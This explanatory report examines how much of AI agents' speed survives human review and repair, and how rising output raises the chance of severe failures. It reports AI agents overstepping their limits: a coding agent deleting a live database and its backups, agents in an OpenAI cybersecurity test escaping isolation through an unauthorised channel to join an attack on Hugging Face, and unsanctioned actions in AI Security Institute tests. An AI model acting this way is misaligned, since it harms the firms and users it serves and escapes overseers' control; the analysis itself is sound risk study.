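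An approval without comments is also weak evidence that the reviewer didn't understand the change, since a reviewer who understands a good change may have nothing to say. Bodkin and colleagues propose a more direct test, the comprehension audit, in which the people responsible for a piece of work explain it to an independent auditor without help from AI. In an invented example, people have reviewed every pull request and every test has passed. The team's leader tells the auditor that the program ignores experiments that stop early, but the code gives them average scores, so an unfinished experiment could win. If the responsible people can't explain a quarter of a laboratory's work, auditing 17 randomly chosen pieces has a 99% chance of finding at least one they can't explain (1 − 0.75^17). Bodkin and colleagues have not yet tried the method in a real laboratory.

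How many more errors escape when human review weakens depends on how many the review was catching before. If reviewers caught few faults that the tests missed, approving work without really checking it lowers quality only a little, though it may mislead whoever relies on the signature. If they caught half, as in the Magentic-UI study, losing their review altogether would double the number of faults that get past this stage.

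### When other people have to do the reviewing

A firm that overloads its own reviewers bears the consequences and can slow down. It has less incentive to do so when somebody else does the reviewing. If an agent lets a person prepare a submission in 10 minutes, that person can produce 240 submissions in a 40-hour week. If a proper review takes two hours, those submissions create 480 hours of work for others, enough to occupy 12 full-time reviewers for a week.

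Scientific publishing has already had to respond to rising output. Naito cites a study of more than two million preprints (papers posted before peer review), in which authors who adopted language models increased their output by 24% to 89%, depending on their field and background. In 2025 the computer-science section of arXiv, the main preprint server for that field, stopped accepting review articles and position papers that had not already passed peer review. It blamed a surge of submissions, largely written with AI. The pressure continued, and in 2026 arXiv limited each person to two submissions a month. The limit restrains prolific authors, but total submissions can still grow if more people submit, and it also delays people whose work is sound.

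Conferences have tried to keep reviewing every submission. At ICLR, a large machine-learning conference, Gan finds that the number of reviews has kept pace with submissions, at about four per paper since 2021. But reviews have become shorter since 2022, and reviewers report less confidence in their judgements. Naito also cites an estimate that 21% of the reviews for the 2026 conference were written entirely by AI.

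Patent offices have less freedom to turn work away. Applications to the Japan Patent Office reached 82,188 in December 2025, about 2.7 times the number in November, and the trade press linked the surge to AI-assisted drafting. An office staffed for November's volume could spend little more than a third of the usual time on each December application, unless it let the queue grow. Applicants would save time on drafting, but the office would have to do more examination, or other firms would have to deal with wrongly granted patents.

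## How much of the speed is left after checking and repair?

An agent may finish in five minutes a job that takes a person most of a day, but somebody still has to review the result and, if it isn't good enough, do the job again. OpenAI's researchers combined these steps in a formula for GDPval, their benchmark of professional work:

expected time = agent time + review time + (1 − w) × human time

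Suppose the agent takes 5 minutes, a review takes 100 and a person working alone takes 400. If w, the share of the agent's outputs that are usable, is 0.5, the expected time is 5 + 100 + 0.5 × 400, or 305 minutes. The firm finishes the job only 1.3 times as fast as the person working alone, although the agent is 80 times as fast.

| Usable outputs (w) | Expected time (min) | Speed relative to a person alone |
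|---|---|---|
| 10% | 465 | 0.9× |
| 26% | 401 | 1.0× |
| 50% | 305 | 1.3× |
| 80% | 185 | 2.2× |
| 100% | 105 | 3.8× |

Using the agent saves time only if w is greater than the combined agent and review time divided by the human time, here 105/400 or about 26%. If w is lower, the agent slows the work down, which may have happened to the few freelancers in Wang and colleagues' study who handed whole tasks to AI. Review time also limits the gain. With w at 50%, an agent that worked instantly would save only 5 more minutes, while halving the review time would save 50 more.

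The formula treats a rejected output as worthless. If a person could repair it in half the time the whole job takes, the 305 minutes would fall to 205, a gain of 2×. But the formula leaves out the time spent writing the instructions, and half an hour of that would raise the 305 minutes to 335. It also counts only hours of work, so a job that waits three days for review looks as fast as one reviewed at once.

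### OpenAI's own estimates

*GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) applied the formula to 220 tasks from 44 occupations. Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience based the tasks on their own work and reported a mean of 404 minutes per task. Other experts in the same occupation compared the models' work with the professionals' without being told which was which, though a model's style sometimes gave it away. The paper used the mean time for a grader's first assessment of a task, 109 minutes, as the review time, and set w to the share of comparisons in which the grader preferred the model's work.

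| Model | w | Speed of the model alone | Speed with one try | Speed with repeated tries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 12.5% | 327× | 0.87× | 0.46× |
| o4-mini | 29.1% | 186× | 1.02× | 1.06× |
| o3 | 35.2% | 161× | 1.08× | 1.28× |
| GPT-5 | 39.0% | 90× | 1.12× | 1.39× |

GPT-5 worked 90 times as fast as the professionals, but after review and rework, the speed gain was only 12% and the financial gain was 18%.

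The last column assumes the person keeps asking the model for new versions until one is good enough, and that every version has the same chance of success. If GPT-5 always succeeded on 39% of the tasks and never on the others, a second try would only add another review. Allowing two tries would then take 429 minutes per task, longer than doing the task without the model. Patwardhan and colleagues argue that their estimate is too low, because a person would improve the instructions after each failure and review the next version faster. Both effects are plausible, but the study measured neither.

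The results also depend on what counts as usable, because an output can be worse than an expert's and still be good enough. When the researchers asked further experts to rate GPT-5's losing outputs, about 29% of the ratings were "bad" or "catastrophic", and the rest were acceptable or better. That implies about 18% of all GPT-5's outputs were unfit for use (0.61 × 0.29). With w at 82%, the gain from one try would be about 2.2× instead of 1.12×. A firm could therefore double its speed by accepting work somewhat worse than its own experts would produce. Its records might show no increase in errors, because nobody would count a dull but correct report as an error.

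Human work also needs review, which the published estimates leave out. If a supervisor also spent 109 minutes reviewing each piece of a professional's work, GPT-5's gain from one try would rise from 1.12× to 1.2×.

The models in this comparison are now old, but newer results don't give a value for w. IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* (2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra scored 6.2 percentage points higher than GPT-6 Astra on GDPval v2, an internal OpenAI test with longer assignments, but gives no absolute score for either model. Artificial Analysis (2026), which runs its own adaptation of the benchmark, rated GPT-6 Astra about 45 Elo points below OpenAI's earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. By the standard Elo formula, GPT-6 Astra's work would be preferred in about 44% of direct comparisons with the earlier model's. These ratings only compare models with each other, so they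 don't show how many of their outputs a firm could use.

Even if w has risen to 100%, the formula gives a maximum gain of about 3.6× on these tasks, assuming GPT-5's working time and a 109-minute review. To gain more, a firm would have to review faster or check only selected outputs.

### When the reviewer misses faults

The formula assumes that the reviewer rejects every unusable output. If the reviewer misses some, the process looks faster because the firm redoes fewer jobs before release. The table uses the first example again, with w at 50%, and assumes that each unusable output the reviewer misses takes 800 minutes to fix later, twice as long as doing the job properly the first time.

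| Unusable outputs caught | Time before release (min) | Apparent speed | Jobs released in an unusable state | Speed after later repair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 305 | 1.3× | 0% | 1.3× |
| 80% | 265 | 1.5× | 10% | 1.2× |
| 54% | 213 | 1.9× | 23% | 1.0× |

The 54% catch rate comes from the study of people reviewing a web-browsing agent. At that rate the firm seems to work 1.9× as fast, but later repairs use up nearly all the time saved. If customers do the repairs, the firm's records will still show the 1.9× speedup.

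Patwardhan and colleagues' estimates also exclude the harm from catastrophic mistakes, such as a wrong diagnosis. Trying GPT-5 once saves 44 minutes per task. Experts rated about 3% of its losing outputs catastrophic, or roughly 1.8% of all its outputs. If reviewers missed half of these, an average loss equivalent to 80 hours of work per missed output would cancel the saving.

### Timing developers at work

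Timing people on whole tasks, including their own checking and repair, directly measures how much of the speed is left. METR did this with software developers in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (2025). Sixteen developers listed 246 tasks on projects they knew well, and METR randomly decided for each task whether they could use AI. The developers had predicted that AI would cut their time by 24%, but tasks took 19% longer when AI was allowed (95% interval 2% to 39%).

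This trial tested the tools of February to June 2025, so it is now mainly of historical interest. Its most lasting lesson may be how wrong the developers' predictions were, because many later claims about AI's speed rely on users' own reports.

In August 2025 METR began a second experiment with newer tools, more than 800 tasks and 57 developers, ten of whom had taken part in the first. METR (2026) reported the results the following February but warned that they were unreliable.

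| Developers | Change in time with AI | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| First trial | +19% | +2% to +39% |
| Second trial, returning developers | −18% | −38% to +9% |
| Second trial, new developers | −4% | −15% to +9% |

Both intervals from the second trial include zero. METR believes the estimates probably understate the true speed-up, because developers withheld the work that suited AI best. More of them refused to take part because they didn't want to do half of their work without AI. A cut in pay from $150 to $50 an hour probably added to the refusals. Among those who took part, 30% to 50% said they had held back some tasks they didn't want to do without AI. One avoided submitting tasks that would take 2 hours with AI and 20 without it.

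Suppose developers hold back a quarter of their tasks from an experiment, and AI would halve the time on those tasks but saves 4% on the rest. If all the tasks are equally long without AI, the experiment would measure a saving of 4%, while the saving across all the tasks would be 15.5%.

*Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (2026), an outside reanalysis, finds a speed-up of about 20%, compared with about 6% in the data overall. Its author chose assumptions that favour a high figure, to see how much of the speed-up selection might hide, and does not offer 20% as a best guess.

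METR also found that developers who ran several agents at once struggled to say how long a task had taken, because they often worked on something else while they waited. Some developers said that the quality of their code, or the number of tests they wrote, depended on whether they could use AI, and a comparison of times alone would miss such differences.

### From code written to software released

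Finishing a task sooner helps users only if the work reaches them. In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) tracked the output of more than 100,000 GitHub developers through the later stages of development, combining public records with confidential Microsoft data on who used which AI tool. They distinguished three generations of tools: autocomplete, which suggests code as a person types; supervised agents, which edit code while the developer watches; and autonomous agents, which work alone and submit a pull request.

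In a matched event study, the researchers compared each developer who started using a tool with a similarly active developer who never adopted it. They took the second developer's records from exactly a year earlier to avoid comparing AI users with people who may be using AI privately. They then measured how each person's weekly output changed from its average over the 11 weeks before adoption. The table gives the gains 21 to 30 weeks after adoption. A commit is a saved set of related code changes, and a release is a numbered version of a program that a project publishes.

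| Output | Autocomplete | Supervised agents | Autonomous agents | Cumulative gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lines of code changed | 228% | 741% | 658% | about 1,630% |
| Commits | 36% | 109% | 34% | about 180% |
| Pull requests | 11% | 65% | 72% | about 150% |
| Projects worked on | 14% | 26% | 14% | about 50% |
| Releases | 10% | 20% | not measured | about 30% |

Developers who adopted all three generations wrote about 17 times as much code and made 2.8 times as many commits, but published only 1.3 times as many releases. The researchers did not separately estimate how autonomous agents affect releases, because these agents can't publish releases themselves.

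People may adopt a tool just as they are about to be busy, which would exaggerate its effect. To test for this, Demirer and colleagues repeated the analysis with two tools that don't use AI. A paid GitHub subscription had no lasting effect on commits, but commits rose 23% after people adopted Docker, which packages software to run on different computers. Docker may itself make developers more productive, so the researchers treat 23% as an upper limit on the bias. The 109% gain from supervised agents is far above that limit, but a 20% gain in releases would be harder to distinguish from bias. Both tools had much smaller effects than AI at every stage, so bias is less likely to explain the whole pattern.

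The averages give every developer equal weight, so someone who goes from one commit a week to two counts as a 100% gain. Supervised agents raised commits by 217% among the least active quarter of developers and by 62% among the most active quarter. A firm with busy professional developers would probably see a gain closer to 62%. The release estimates exclude anyone who had published nothing in the weeks before adoption, which leaves only 2,800 of the 17,346 Claude Code users in the commit analysis.

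These gains are compatible with the slowdown in METR's first trial. METR timed experienced developers on particular tasks, while Demirer and colleagues counted activity. A developer can make more commits by working longer hours or by starting projects that weren't worthwhile before, and neither saves time on a given task.

### Why much more code adds so little

Demirer and colleagues explain the pattern with a model in which each stage combines the output of the stage before with human effort, such as reviewing, testing and deciding what to publish. Extra code helps more if it can replace that effort. Economists measure how easily one input replaces another with the elasticity of substitution (σ), which is different from the error elasticity. It is the percentage by which a producer changes the ratio of two inputs when their relative price changes by 1%. The researchers estimate σ at 0.25,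 so if human effort became 1% more expensive relative to code, a producer would raise the ratio of code to effort by only 0.25%, which means the two inputs have to grow nearly together.

If code output grows by a factor of A and human effort stays the same, the next stage's output grows by a factor of

[θ × A^ρ + (1 − θ)]^(1/ρ), where ρ = (σ − 1)/σ

Here θ is the initial weight of the earlier stage's output. As an illustration, if the weights are equal (θ = 0.5) and σ is 0.25, then ρ is −3 and the factor becomes (0.5/A³ + 0.5)^(−1/3). As A grows without limit, the first term disappears and the factor approaches 0.5^(−1/3), or 1.26. Unlimited code would therefore raise the final product by only 26%.

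| Growth in code | Growth in product, σ = 0.25 | σ = 0.5 | σ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2× | 1.21× | 1.33× | 1.41× |
| 10× | 1.26× | 1.82× | 3.16× |
| Unlimited | 1.26× | 2× | No limit |

At σ = 0.25, most of the possible gain comes from the first doubling of code. After that, human effort is almost the only limit on the result.

The 26% is an example, not the paper's estimate for software. The weight that best fits the autocomplete data is 0.75, which limits the gain from one stage to 59%. Code then passes through five more stages before release, and each reduces the gain further. With the fitted values, unlimited code would raise releases by about 9%, hardly more than the model predicts for autocomplete. Supervised agents raised releases by 20%, and the researchers attribute gains beyond the model's prediction to agents helping with later stages as well as writing code.

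Demirer and colleagues call the model highly stylised and do not claim to have identified the true production process. They fitted it to a single tool and assumed the same σ and θ at every stage. The limit also holds only while human effort is fixed. If developers used the time they saved writing code to double their effort on reviewing and testing, twice as much code could produce twice as much finished software. Better agents could also take over more of the later stages.

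### Does the smaller gain in releases mean more defects?

The fall from 180% to 30% could have causes other than faulty AI-written code. Careful reviewers might be holding back bad changes, in which case quality could be rising. Teams might also publish on a fixed schedule and put more into each release. The figures imply roughly 2.2 times as many commits per release (2.8 / 1.3), although the two averages cover different groups of developers. If every commit reached a release and was as likely to be faulty as before, each release would still contain about 2.2 times as many faults.

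The study has no count of bugs, so its only evidence on quality is how people respond to new apps. New apps on Apple's App Store rose from 30,000–50,000 a month to about 100,000 by April 2026. Chrome extensions more than doubled from their 2023 level, and Google Play's long decline in new apps ended. Growth did not accelerate on SourceForge, an older site for desktop software. In the three stores where the researchers could measure use, each month's new apps did not attract more ratings or downloads in total during their first three months than earlier months' apps had. On the App Store, the share of new apps with fewer than 10 ratings after three months grew from about 79% to 86%.

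Poor quality could explain this, but so could limited attention, since people's time for apps doesn't double when the number of apps does. New products may also need more than three months to find users. Demirer and colleagues say their data can't separate low quality from slow discovery. Crash reports or complaints per thousand users would help, because a well-made app should have a low rate of both even if few people have found it.

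## Does more output raise the risk of a severe failure?

An agent with a low average error rate can still cause a rare, very large loss. Suppose a firm can choose between two agents that each take 10,000 actions a day. The first makes an error in 5% of its actions, and each error costs $1. The second makes $1 errors in 1% of its actions, but one in 100 million of its actions causes a $1 million loss. Over a year, the first agent's errors cost $182,500, while the second's cost about $73,000 on average, including the rare loss. The second agent also has a 3.6% chance each year of causing at least one $1 million loss. A large firm should choose the second agent, but a small firm that such a loss would bankrupt could reasonably choose the first despite its higher average cost.

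### How rare events add up

If each action has probability p of causing severe harm, and N actions are independent, the chance that all of them are harmless is (1 − p)^N. Therefore

chance of at least one severe event = 1 − (1 − p)^N

If one action in 100,000 causes severe harm and a firm's agents take 10,000 actions a day, the chance of at least one such event is about 10% in a day and 95% in 30 days.

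| Chance of severe harm per action | In one day | In 30 days | In one year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100,000 | 9.5% | 95% | Almost 100% |
| 1 in 1 million | 1.0% | 26% | 97% |
| 1 in 10 million | 0.1% | 3.0% | 31% |

When the chance of a severe failure is small, it grows almost in proportion to output. If each action has a 1 in 10 million chance of causing a severe failure, tripling the number of actions raises the chance of at least one in 30 days from 3.0% to 8.6%. Once a failure is nearly certain, its chance can hardly rise, so the expected number of failures is a better measure. At 1 in 100,000 per action, tripling output raises that number from 3 to 9 in 30 days.

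To keep the yearly chance at 1% with 10,000 actions a day, the firm would need a p of about 1 in 360 million. Checks can lower p, but the remaining risk adds up over many actions. A guardrail that missed 17% of dangerous actions, as Claude Code's did in one of Anthropic's tests, would cut the 30-day chance in the first row from 95% to 40%.

A firm also can't learn much about p from a clean record. After 30 days and 300,000 actions without severe harm, it could be 95% confident only that p is at most about 1 in 100,000. To show that p is at most 1 in 10 million, it would need 30 million actions without severe harm, which would take about eight years. By then it would probably have changed models several times, and each change could alter p.

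### Total harm or harm per unit of benefit

In Naito's example, a review agency with 1,000 applications and a 2% error rate makes 20 harmful approvals. When applications triple to 3,000 and the error rate halves to 1%, it makes 30. Naito concludes that the system as a whole becomes more dangerous even though each review is more accurate.

Whether society is worse off depends on the value of the additional approvals. If all the harmless approvals in the example are useful, the agency has made 1,990 more useful approvals and 10 more harmful ones. The larger volume does more good than harm unless one harmful approval outweighs 199 useful ones. If the additional approvals are worth only a tenth as much as the earlier ones, the larger volume does more harm than good once one harmful approval outweighs about 20 of the earlier useful ones. In Demirer and colleagues' data, more new apps did not bring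 more total downloads, which suggests that extra output can be worth much less.

This calculation lets one person's gain offset another's loss. That is reasonable when a firm uses agents for its own bookkeeping, bears the consequences of its agents' mistakes and could survive the worst of them. It is harder to defend when applicants benefit and patients or bystanders are harmed, since the people harmed gain nothing from the other approvals. Total harm is also the better measure when the harm is irreversible or when a firm or society can absorb only so much of it.

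Naito applies his argument only to fields where errors can do severe or irreversible damage, no mechanical check can establish what is correct, people or organisations are accountable for mistakes, and anyone can submit work. He includes scientific publishing because doctors and governments act on papers. In 2020 the World Health Organization paused part of a major drug trial because of a single paper. Nobody could verify the paper's data, and the journal later retracted it.

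The two measures move in the same direction when agents replace people without adding to the volume of work. If agents took over the original 1,000 applications and halved the error rate, harmful approvals would fall from 20 to 10, and harm per useful approval would also fall. Naito excludes AI-assisted diagnosis by a hospital's existing staff from his argument because the number of patients, not the speed of the AI, determines the volume.

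### What determines the size of a loss

The formula gives the chance of a severe event but not the size of the loss, which depends on what the agent has permission to change, how quickly someone notices, and how much of the damage can be undone. Suppose an agent corrupts another 100 customer records every hour in a database of 50,000. It will have corrupted 200 records if someone stops it after two hours, and 2,400 if it runs for a day.

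| Conditions | Records damaged | Permanently lost |
|---|---|---|
| Full access, noticed after 30 days, no backup | 50,000 | 50,000 |
| Access to only 2,000 records | 2,000 | 2,000 |
| Noticed after 8 hours | 800 | 800 |
| Backup restores 95% | 50,000 | 2,500 |
| All three protections | 800 | 40 |

The protections partly overlap. If someone notices the fault after eight hours, the limit of 2,000 records makes no difference, but it protects the firm if nobody notices. Backups also depend on someone noticing in time, because a firm that keeps copies for only two weeks has no clean copy of a record that an agent corrupted a month ago.

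When a failure goes undetected, small losses can add up to a severe one. In *Amazon's AI agents racked up huge bills while executives try to explain*, Udinmwen (2026) reports that one failed deployment of Claude cost Amazon $1.8 million and went unnoticed for nearly five months. If the spending was spread evenly, it came to about $12,000 a day, and a weekly check of the bills would have limited the loss to roughly $84,000.

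### A database deleted in nine seconds

Detection can't limit the damage if the agent finishes before anyone can react. On 24 April 2026, PocketOS, which makes software for car-rental businesses, lost its live database and the backups stored with it. Tom's Hardware reported the founder's account that Cursor, a coding agent running Claude Opus 4.6, deleted both in nine seconds.

The AI Incident Database's *Railway API* page lists this as incident 1469. According to the page, the agent was working on a task in the staging environment, a separate copy of the system for testing. The agent reportedly used an access token with broad permissions to delete a storage volume at Railway, the company that hosted the data. The deletion disrupted PocketOS and the rental businesses that relied on it.

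The agent's wrong action started the failure, but two other conditions made it severe. The token let an agent with a testing task delete live data, and deleting the database also wiped the backups. A token that worked only in the staging environment would have protected the live data whatever the agent did. A backup that the same token could not delete would have let PocketOS recover by itself.

PocketOS first heard that Railway could not recover the data. Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database gets their data* reports that Railway then restored it and extended a policy of delaying deletions by 48 hours. PocketOS suffered a serious interruption, but not the permanent loss it had expected. The same deletion could have ruined a firm whose host could not recover the files.

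Something similar happened to DataTalks.Club, an online course platform. *How I Dropped Our Production Database and Now Pay 10% More* describes how the platform's owner was moving another website to Amazon's cloud service with an agent's help. The agent ran a command in Terraform, a tool that creates and removes cloud infrastructure, and wiped the live systems behind the course platform. The owner recovered the database. In both cases the agent destroyed something outside its task, which suggests that it had too much access as well as making a wrong decision.

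The PocketOS deletion shows how little time an agent may leave for a person to intervene. But neither case shows that agents delete databases more often than people, who have also wiped live databases by accident.

### Amazon's outages

The causes of Amazon's outages in early 2026 are disputed. *Amazon puts humans further back in the loop* (Roytburg, 2026) reports that four severe incidents hit the company's shopping site in one week, including a six-hour failure during which customers could not check out or see prices. More than 22,000 users reported problems to the tracking site Downdetector during one of the outages, according to *Proceed with caution* (Rogelberg, 2026).

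The Financial Times then obtained a briefing note for an internal meeting about the outages. According to the newspaper's report, as relayed in Ars Technica's *After outages, Amazon to make senior engineers sign off on AI-assisted changes* (2026), the note described a "trend of incidents" with a "high blast radius", meaning that each affected a lot at once. It listed "Gen-AI assisted changes" among several factors. The newspaper also reported that junior and mid-level engineers would now need a more senior engineer to sign off any AI-assisted change (quoted in Orosz, 2026, *Are AI agents actually slowing us down?*).

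Amazon disputed much of this in a public reply. It also disputed an earlier Financial Times report about a December 2025 interruption at Amazon Web Services (AWS), its cloud business.

| Question | Financial Times | Amazon |
|---|---|---|
| Did AI contribute to the retail outages? | The briefing note listed AI-assisted changes among the factors | One incident involved an AI tool, and none involved AI-written code |
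| Did Amazon introduce a senior sign-off rule? | Yes, for AI-assisted changes by junior and mid-level engineers | No new approval requirements |
| What caused the AWS interruption? | Amazon's coding agent, Kiro, chose to "delete and recreate the environment" | User error, because an access role was wrongly configured |

In the one retail incident that involved AI, an engineer followed inaccurate advice that an AI tool had drawn from an outdated internal wiki. Amazon says the cause was unrelated to AI, because its systems let the engineer's mistake spread further than it should have. Both explanations can be partly right, since the bad advice helped start the failure and weak controls made it larger.

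Someone removed the reference to AI from the briefing note before the meeting, according to the Financial Times, which saw both versions. The removal could mean that Amazon had found the claim to be wrong or wanted to avoid embarrassment. Amazon was also cutting about 30,000 corporate jobs in the months around the outages, and losing experienced staff could have made failures more likely. Without knowing how many changes engineers made before and after they adopted AI, we can't tell from the outages whether greater output raised the risk.

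The two sides agree more about the AWS event than the dispute suggests. The Financial Times reported a 13-hour interruption to a tool that helps customers track their cloud costs. Amazon says the interruption affected one service in one of its 39 regions and that no customer contacted it about it. Jacobs's *Amazon says AWS AI tools were involved in two outages* quotes a company statement that the engineer had broader permissions than expected. TechTarget's *AWS Kiro 'user error' reflects common AI coding review gap* notes that Amazon neither confirmed nor denied that Kiro had deleted the environment. If Kiro did delete it, excessive permissions let an agent's wrong decision cause an outage, much as at PocketOS.

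Orosz holds engineers responsible for what they let an agent do, but adds that they may not foresee how it will cause damage until it happens. The same tool can therefore be safe in one team and dangerous in another, depending on what it can access.

### When many agents fail together

The rare-event formula assumes that one agent's failure doesn't make another's more likely. If it does, failures cluster, so days with severe events are rarer but worse for the same average harm. For example, if the expected 0.1 severe events a day always came in groups of ten, the chance of any on a given day would fall from 9.5% to about 1%, but ten would happen at once. Shared errors widen the spread of outcomes in ordinary work in the same way, but the effect matters more here because a firm that could survive ten separate losses might not survive ten in one day.

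METR reported an extreme case in August 2026. The month before, about 700 of some 1,200 AI agents in an OpenAI test of cybersecurity skills joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. The test was supposed to keep the agents apart, but they exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files through an unauthorised channel.

If each agent had a 10% chance of joining, independently of the others, about 120 would have joined, and a group of 700 would have been practically impossible. The agents' failures were therefore linked. Contact between them is a likely reason, although a shared model and similar instructions could have produced some of the same behaviour without it. The attack shows that a firm can't treat agents as independent just because it meant to isolate them. But it was a single incident in a test of hacking ability, so it can't show how often agents doing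 invoices or reports would fail together.

Unsanctioned actions can also cluster within a single agent's work. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, recorded 19 such actions in 10 of 122 test runs (8%, with a 95% interval of roughly 5% to 14%). If the 19 actions had been spread randomly across the runs, they would have affected about 18 runs. An agent that has taken one unsanctioned action may be more likely to take another, or some tasks may offer more opportunities for them.

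The 8% can't be used as p for ordinary work, because it is a share of whole runs, each made up of many actions, and an unsanctioned action need not cause severe harm. The rate also depends on the tasks, the agents' access and what the testers count as unsanctioned.

### Do limits on agents reduce losses?

Recovery measures have the most direct evidence. PocketOS and DataTalks.Club both got their data back, so their losses were much smaller than if the deletions had been final. A 48-hour delay before deletion would make many otherwise permanent losses temporary, if someone noticed in that time. Two cases can't show how often recovery succeeds, and recovery can't help with harm that spreads beyond the firm's own systems, such as a leaked medical record.

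Being able to undo changes may also encourage people to make more of them, as in Alenezi's simulation. Rollback then reduces total harm only if it lowers the harm per failure enough to outweigh the increase in failures.

The evidence for narrow permissions comes mainly from expert advice and particular incidents. TechTarget quotes Kyler Middleton, a software engineer at the healthcare technology company Veradigm, who says that engineers should generally not be able to run commands on live systems, with or without AI. After the December interruption, Amazon made peer review mandatory for access to live systems. The reasoning is strong, because an agent can't delete what it can't access. But incident reports leave out the firms that gave agents broad access and had no trouble, so they can't be used to estimate how much narrow permissions reduce the risk.

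It is also unclear whether extra scrutiny reduced incidents in Amazon's retail business. Whatever the truth about the sign-off rule, a senior executive told staff that Amazon would introduce "controlled friction" for changes to the most important parts of the shopping site. NDTV reports that this was part of a 90-day "code safety reset" and that engineers also had to document changes before releasing them. Amazon has not published figures showing whether incidents fell afterward. Even if they did, the extra scrutiny might not be the reason, since an unusually bad week is likely to be followed by better ones anyway.

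Staged release means giving a change to a few users first and to the rest only if nothing goes wrong. Suppose a firm starts with 1% of its users and catches 80% of harmful changes at that stage. If harm is proportional to the number of users affected, the expected harm falls to about 21% of what it would otherwise be (0.8 × 1% + 0.2 × 100%). This result is calculated from assumed figures, not measured. Nearly all of the remaining harm comes from changes the first stage misses. A fault that takes months to appear would pass through every stage, and staging doesn't limit the harm from a deletion that an agent carries out directly.

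A rate limit caps how much an agent can do in a given time. Cutting all actions from 10,000 a day to 1,000 would lower the daily chance of a severe event in the first example from 9.5% to 1%, but the firm would lose 90% of its output. Limiting only dangerous actions reduces output far less. If all the risk came from 200 deletions and payments a day, limiting those to 20 would reduce the risk by the same amount and cut output by only 1.8%.

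Naito proposes a similar limit for patent offices and journals, where each verified person could make only a set number of ordinary submissions per period. The office would also cap its reviewers' total hours and carry unfinished work into the next period. This protects the time spent on each review, so overload causes visible delays instead of errors that the office often can't see.

In Naito's simulation of fields with rapidly growing volume, limits on submissions delayed overload longer than better supervision alone in about 80% of runs, with a median gain of three years. The limits rarely had any effect where volume was stable. Naito chose the input ranges himself, so the results depend on his assumptions and do not show that the limits work in practice.

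People adapt to limits. After the European Patent Office began charging more for applications with many claims (the separate statements of what an invention covers), applicants filed fewer claims but kept the same breadth of protection. A limit on an agent has the same weakness if it counts actions and ignores their size. PocketOS lost its database and backups in nine seconds, and a limit of 20 deletions a day might well have allowed it.

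## Which checks are worth their cost, and who should do them?

A check is worth doing if it prevents more loss than it costs. Without it, a piece of work that has a chance e of being faulty causes an expected loss of e × L, where L is the loss from an escaped error. A check that stops a share d of the faults lowers this to e × (1 − d) × L. If the check costs k, it therefore pays when

e × d × L > k

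Suppose a person can check one of an agent's changes for $10 and catches 60% of faults.

| Change | e | L | Expected saving | Gain after paying for the check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text fix | 2% | $50 | $0.60 | −$9.40 |
| Payment change | 5% | $20,000 | $600 | $590 |

The check saves a thousand times as much on the payment change, mostly because the loss is 400 times as large, while the error rate is only 2.5 times as high.

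False alarms add to the cost of checking. If the reviewer wrongly rejects 5% of good work and redoing a piece costs $100, each check costs nearly $15 instead of $10. The values of e and d must also be those that apply after any earlier checks. If automatic tests already stop 80% of faulty payment changes, e falls to about 1%, and a person who catches 60% of the remaining faults saves $120 per check. In Anthropic's test of Claude Code, people stopped only about 5% of the dangerous commands that the guardrail had let through. At that rate, the check would save only the $10 it costs.

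### When the loss is uncertain

The rule uses the average loss, which can be far from the typical loss. Suppose 999 of every 1,000 faulty text fixes cost $50 each, but one misstates a price and costs $1 million. The average loss is then about $1,050, and the check saves $12.60, which makes it just worth doing. If the expensive mistake happens half as often, the check saves $6.60 and isn't worth doing. No firm could tell which case it faces from a few months of records. A cheaper check, such as a program that holds back only the text fixes that contain a price, may avoid the problem.

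Averages are also misleading when the changes most likely to be wrong also cause the largest losses. Suppose half of the payment changes have an error rate of 1% and lose $1,000 per error, while the other half have an error rate of 9% and lose $39,000 per error. The averages are still 5% and $20,000, but the check saves $6 per change in the first half and $2,106 per change in the second, so the firm should check only the second half.

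### When reviewers are short of time

At $60 an hour, a ten-minute check costs $10, and a reviewer can do 48 in an eight-hour day. Suppose checking would save at least $10 on each of 100 items a day, and the 48th most valuable check saves $90. A check that saves $40 is then a bad use of the reviewer's time, because it displaces one that saves at least $90. The effective cost of the ten minutes is $90. The firm would gain from hiring a second reviewer, but until it does, it should rank checks by how much they save per minute.

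Ranking items only by their chance of being wrong can waste time, because reviewers find some faults much more easily than others. If an item has a 30% chance of being faulty but the reviewer would notice only 5% of such faults, checking it catches a fault 1.5% of the time. It is better to check an item with a 5% chance of an obvious fault that the reviewer would notice 80% of the time, because that catches a fault 4% of the time. *Risk Is Not Review Value* (2026), a paper on choosing which AI answers to review on a fixed budget, includes a related measure under which reviewing a wrong answer earns no credit unless there is a definite rule for repairing it.

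### One reader or two: a trial in breast-cancer screening

The strongest evidence on how to divide scarce checks comes from breast-cancer screening in Sweden, where two radiologists normally read every mammogram (an X-ray of the breast). The MASAI trial randomly assigned 105,934 women to this standard method or to screening with an AI system. In the AI group, the system scored each mammogram from 1 to 10 for cancer risk. One radiologist read the mammograms that scored 1 to 9, and two read those that scored 10.

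*Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer* (Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues, 2025) reports the trial's workload and the cancers detected. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports the final results. Interval cancers are those that screening did not detect and that doctors diagnosed before the next round, or within two years of a woman's last round. They are the trial's closest equivalent to escaped errors, although some may have developed only after the screening.

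| Outcome | With AI scores | Two readers, no AI |
|---|---|---|
| Women analysed | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Readings by radiologists | 61,248 | 109,692 |
| Cancers detected | 338 | 262 |
| False positives | 772 | 765 |
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Share of cancers that screening caught | 80.5% | 73.8% |

Radiologists did 44.2% fewer readings and found 29% more cancers (95% interval 9% to 51%), with almost the same number of false positives. The rate of interval cancers was 0.88 times the standard rate (95% interval 0.65 to 1.18). This met the trial's goal of ruling out an increase of 20% or more, but it does not show that interval cancers became rarer.

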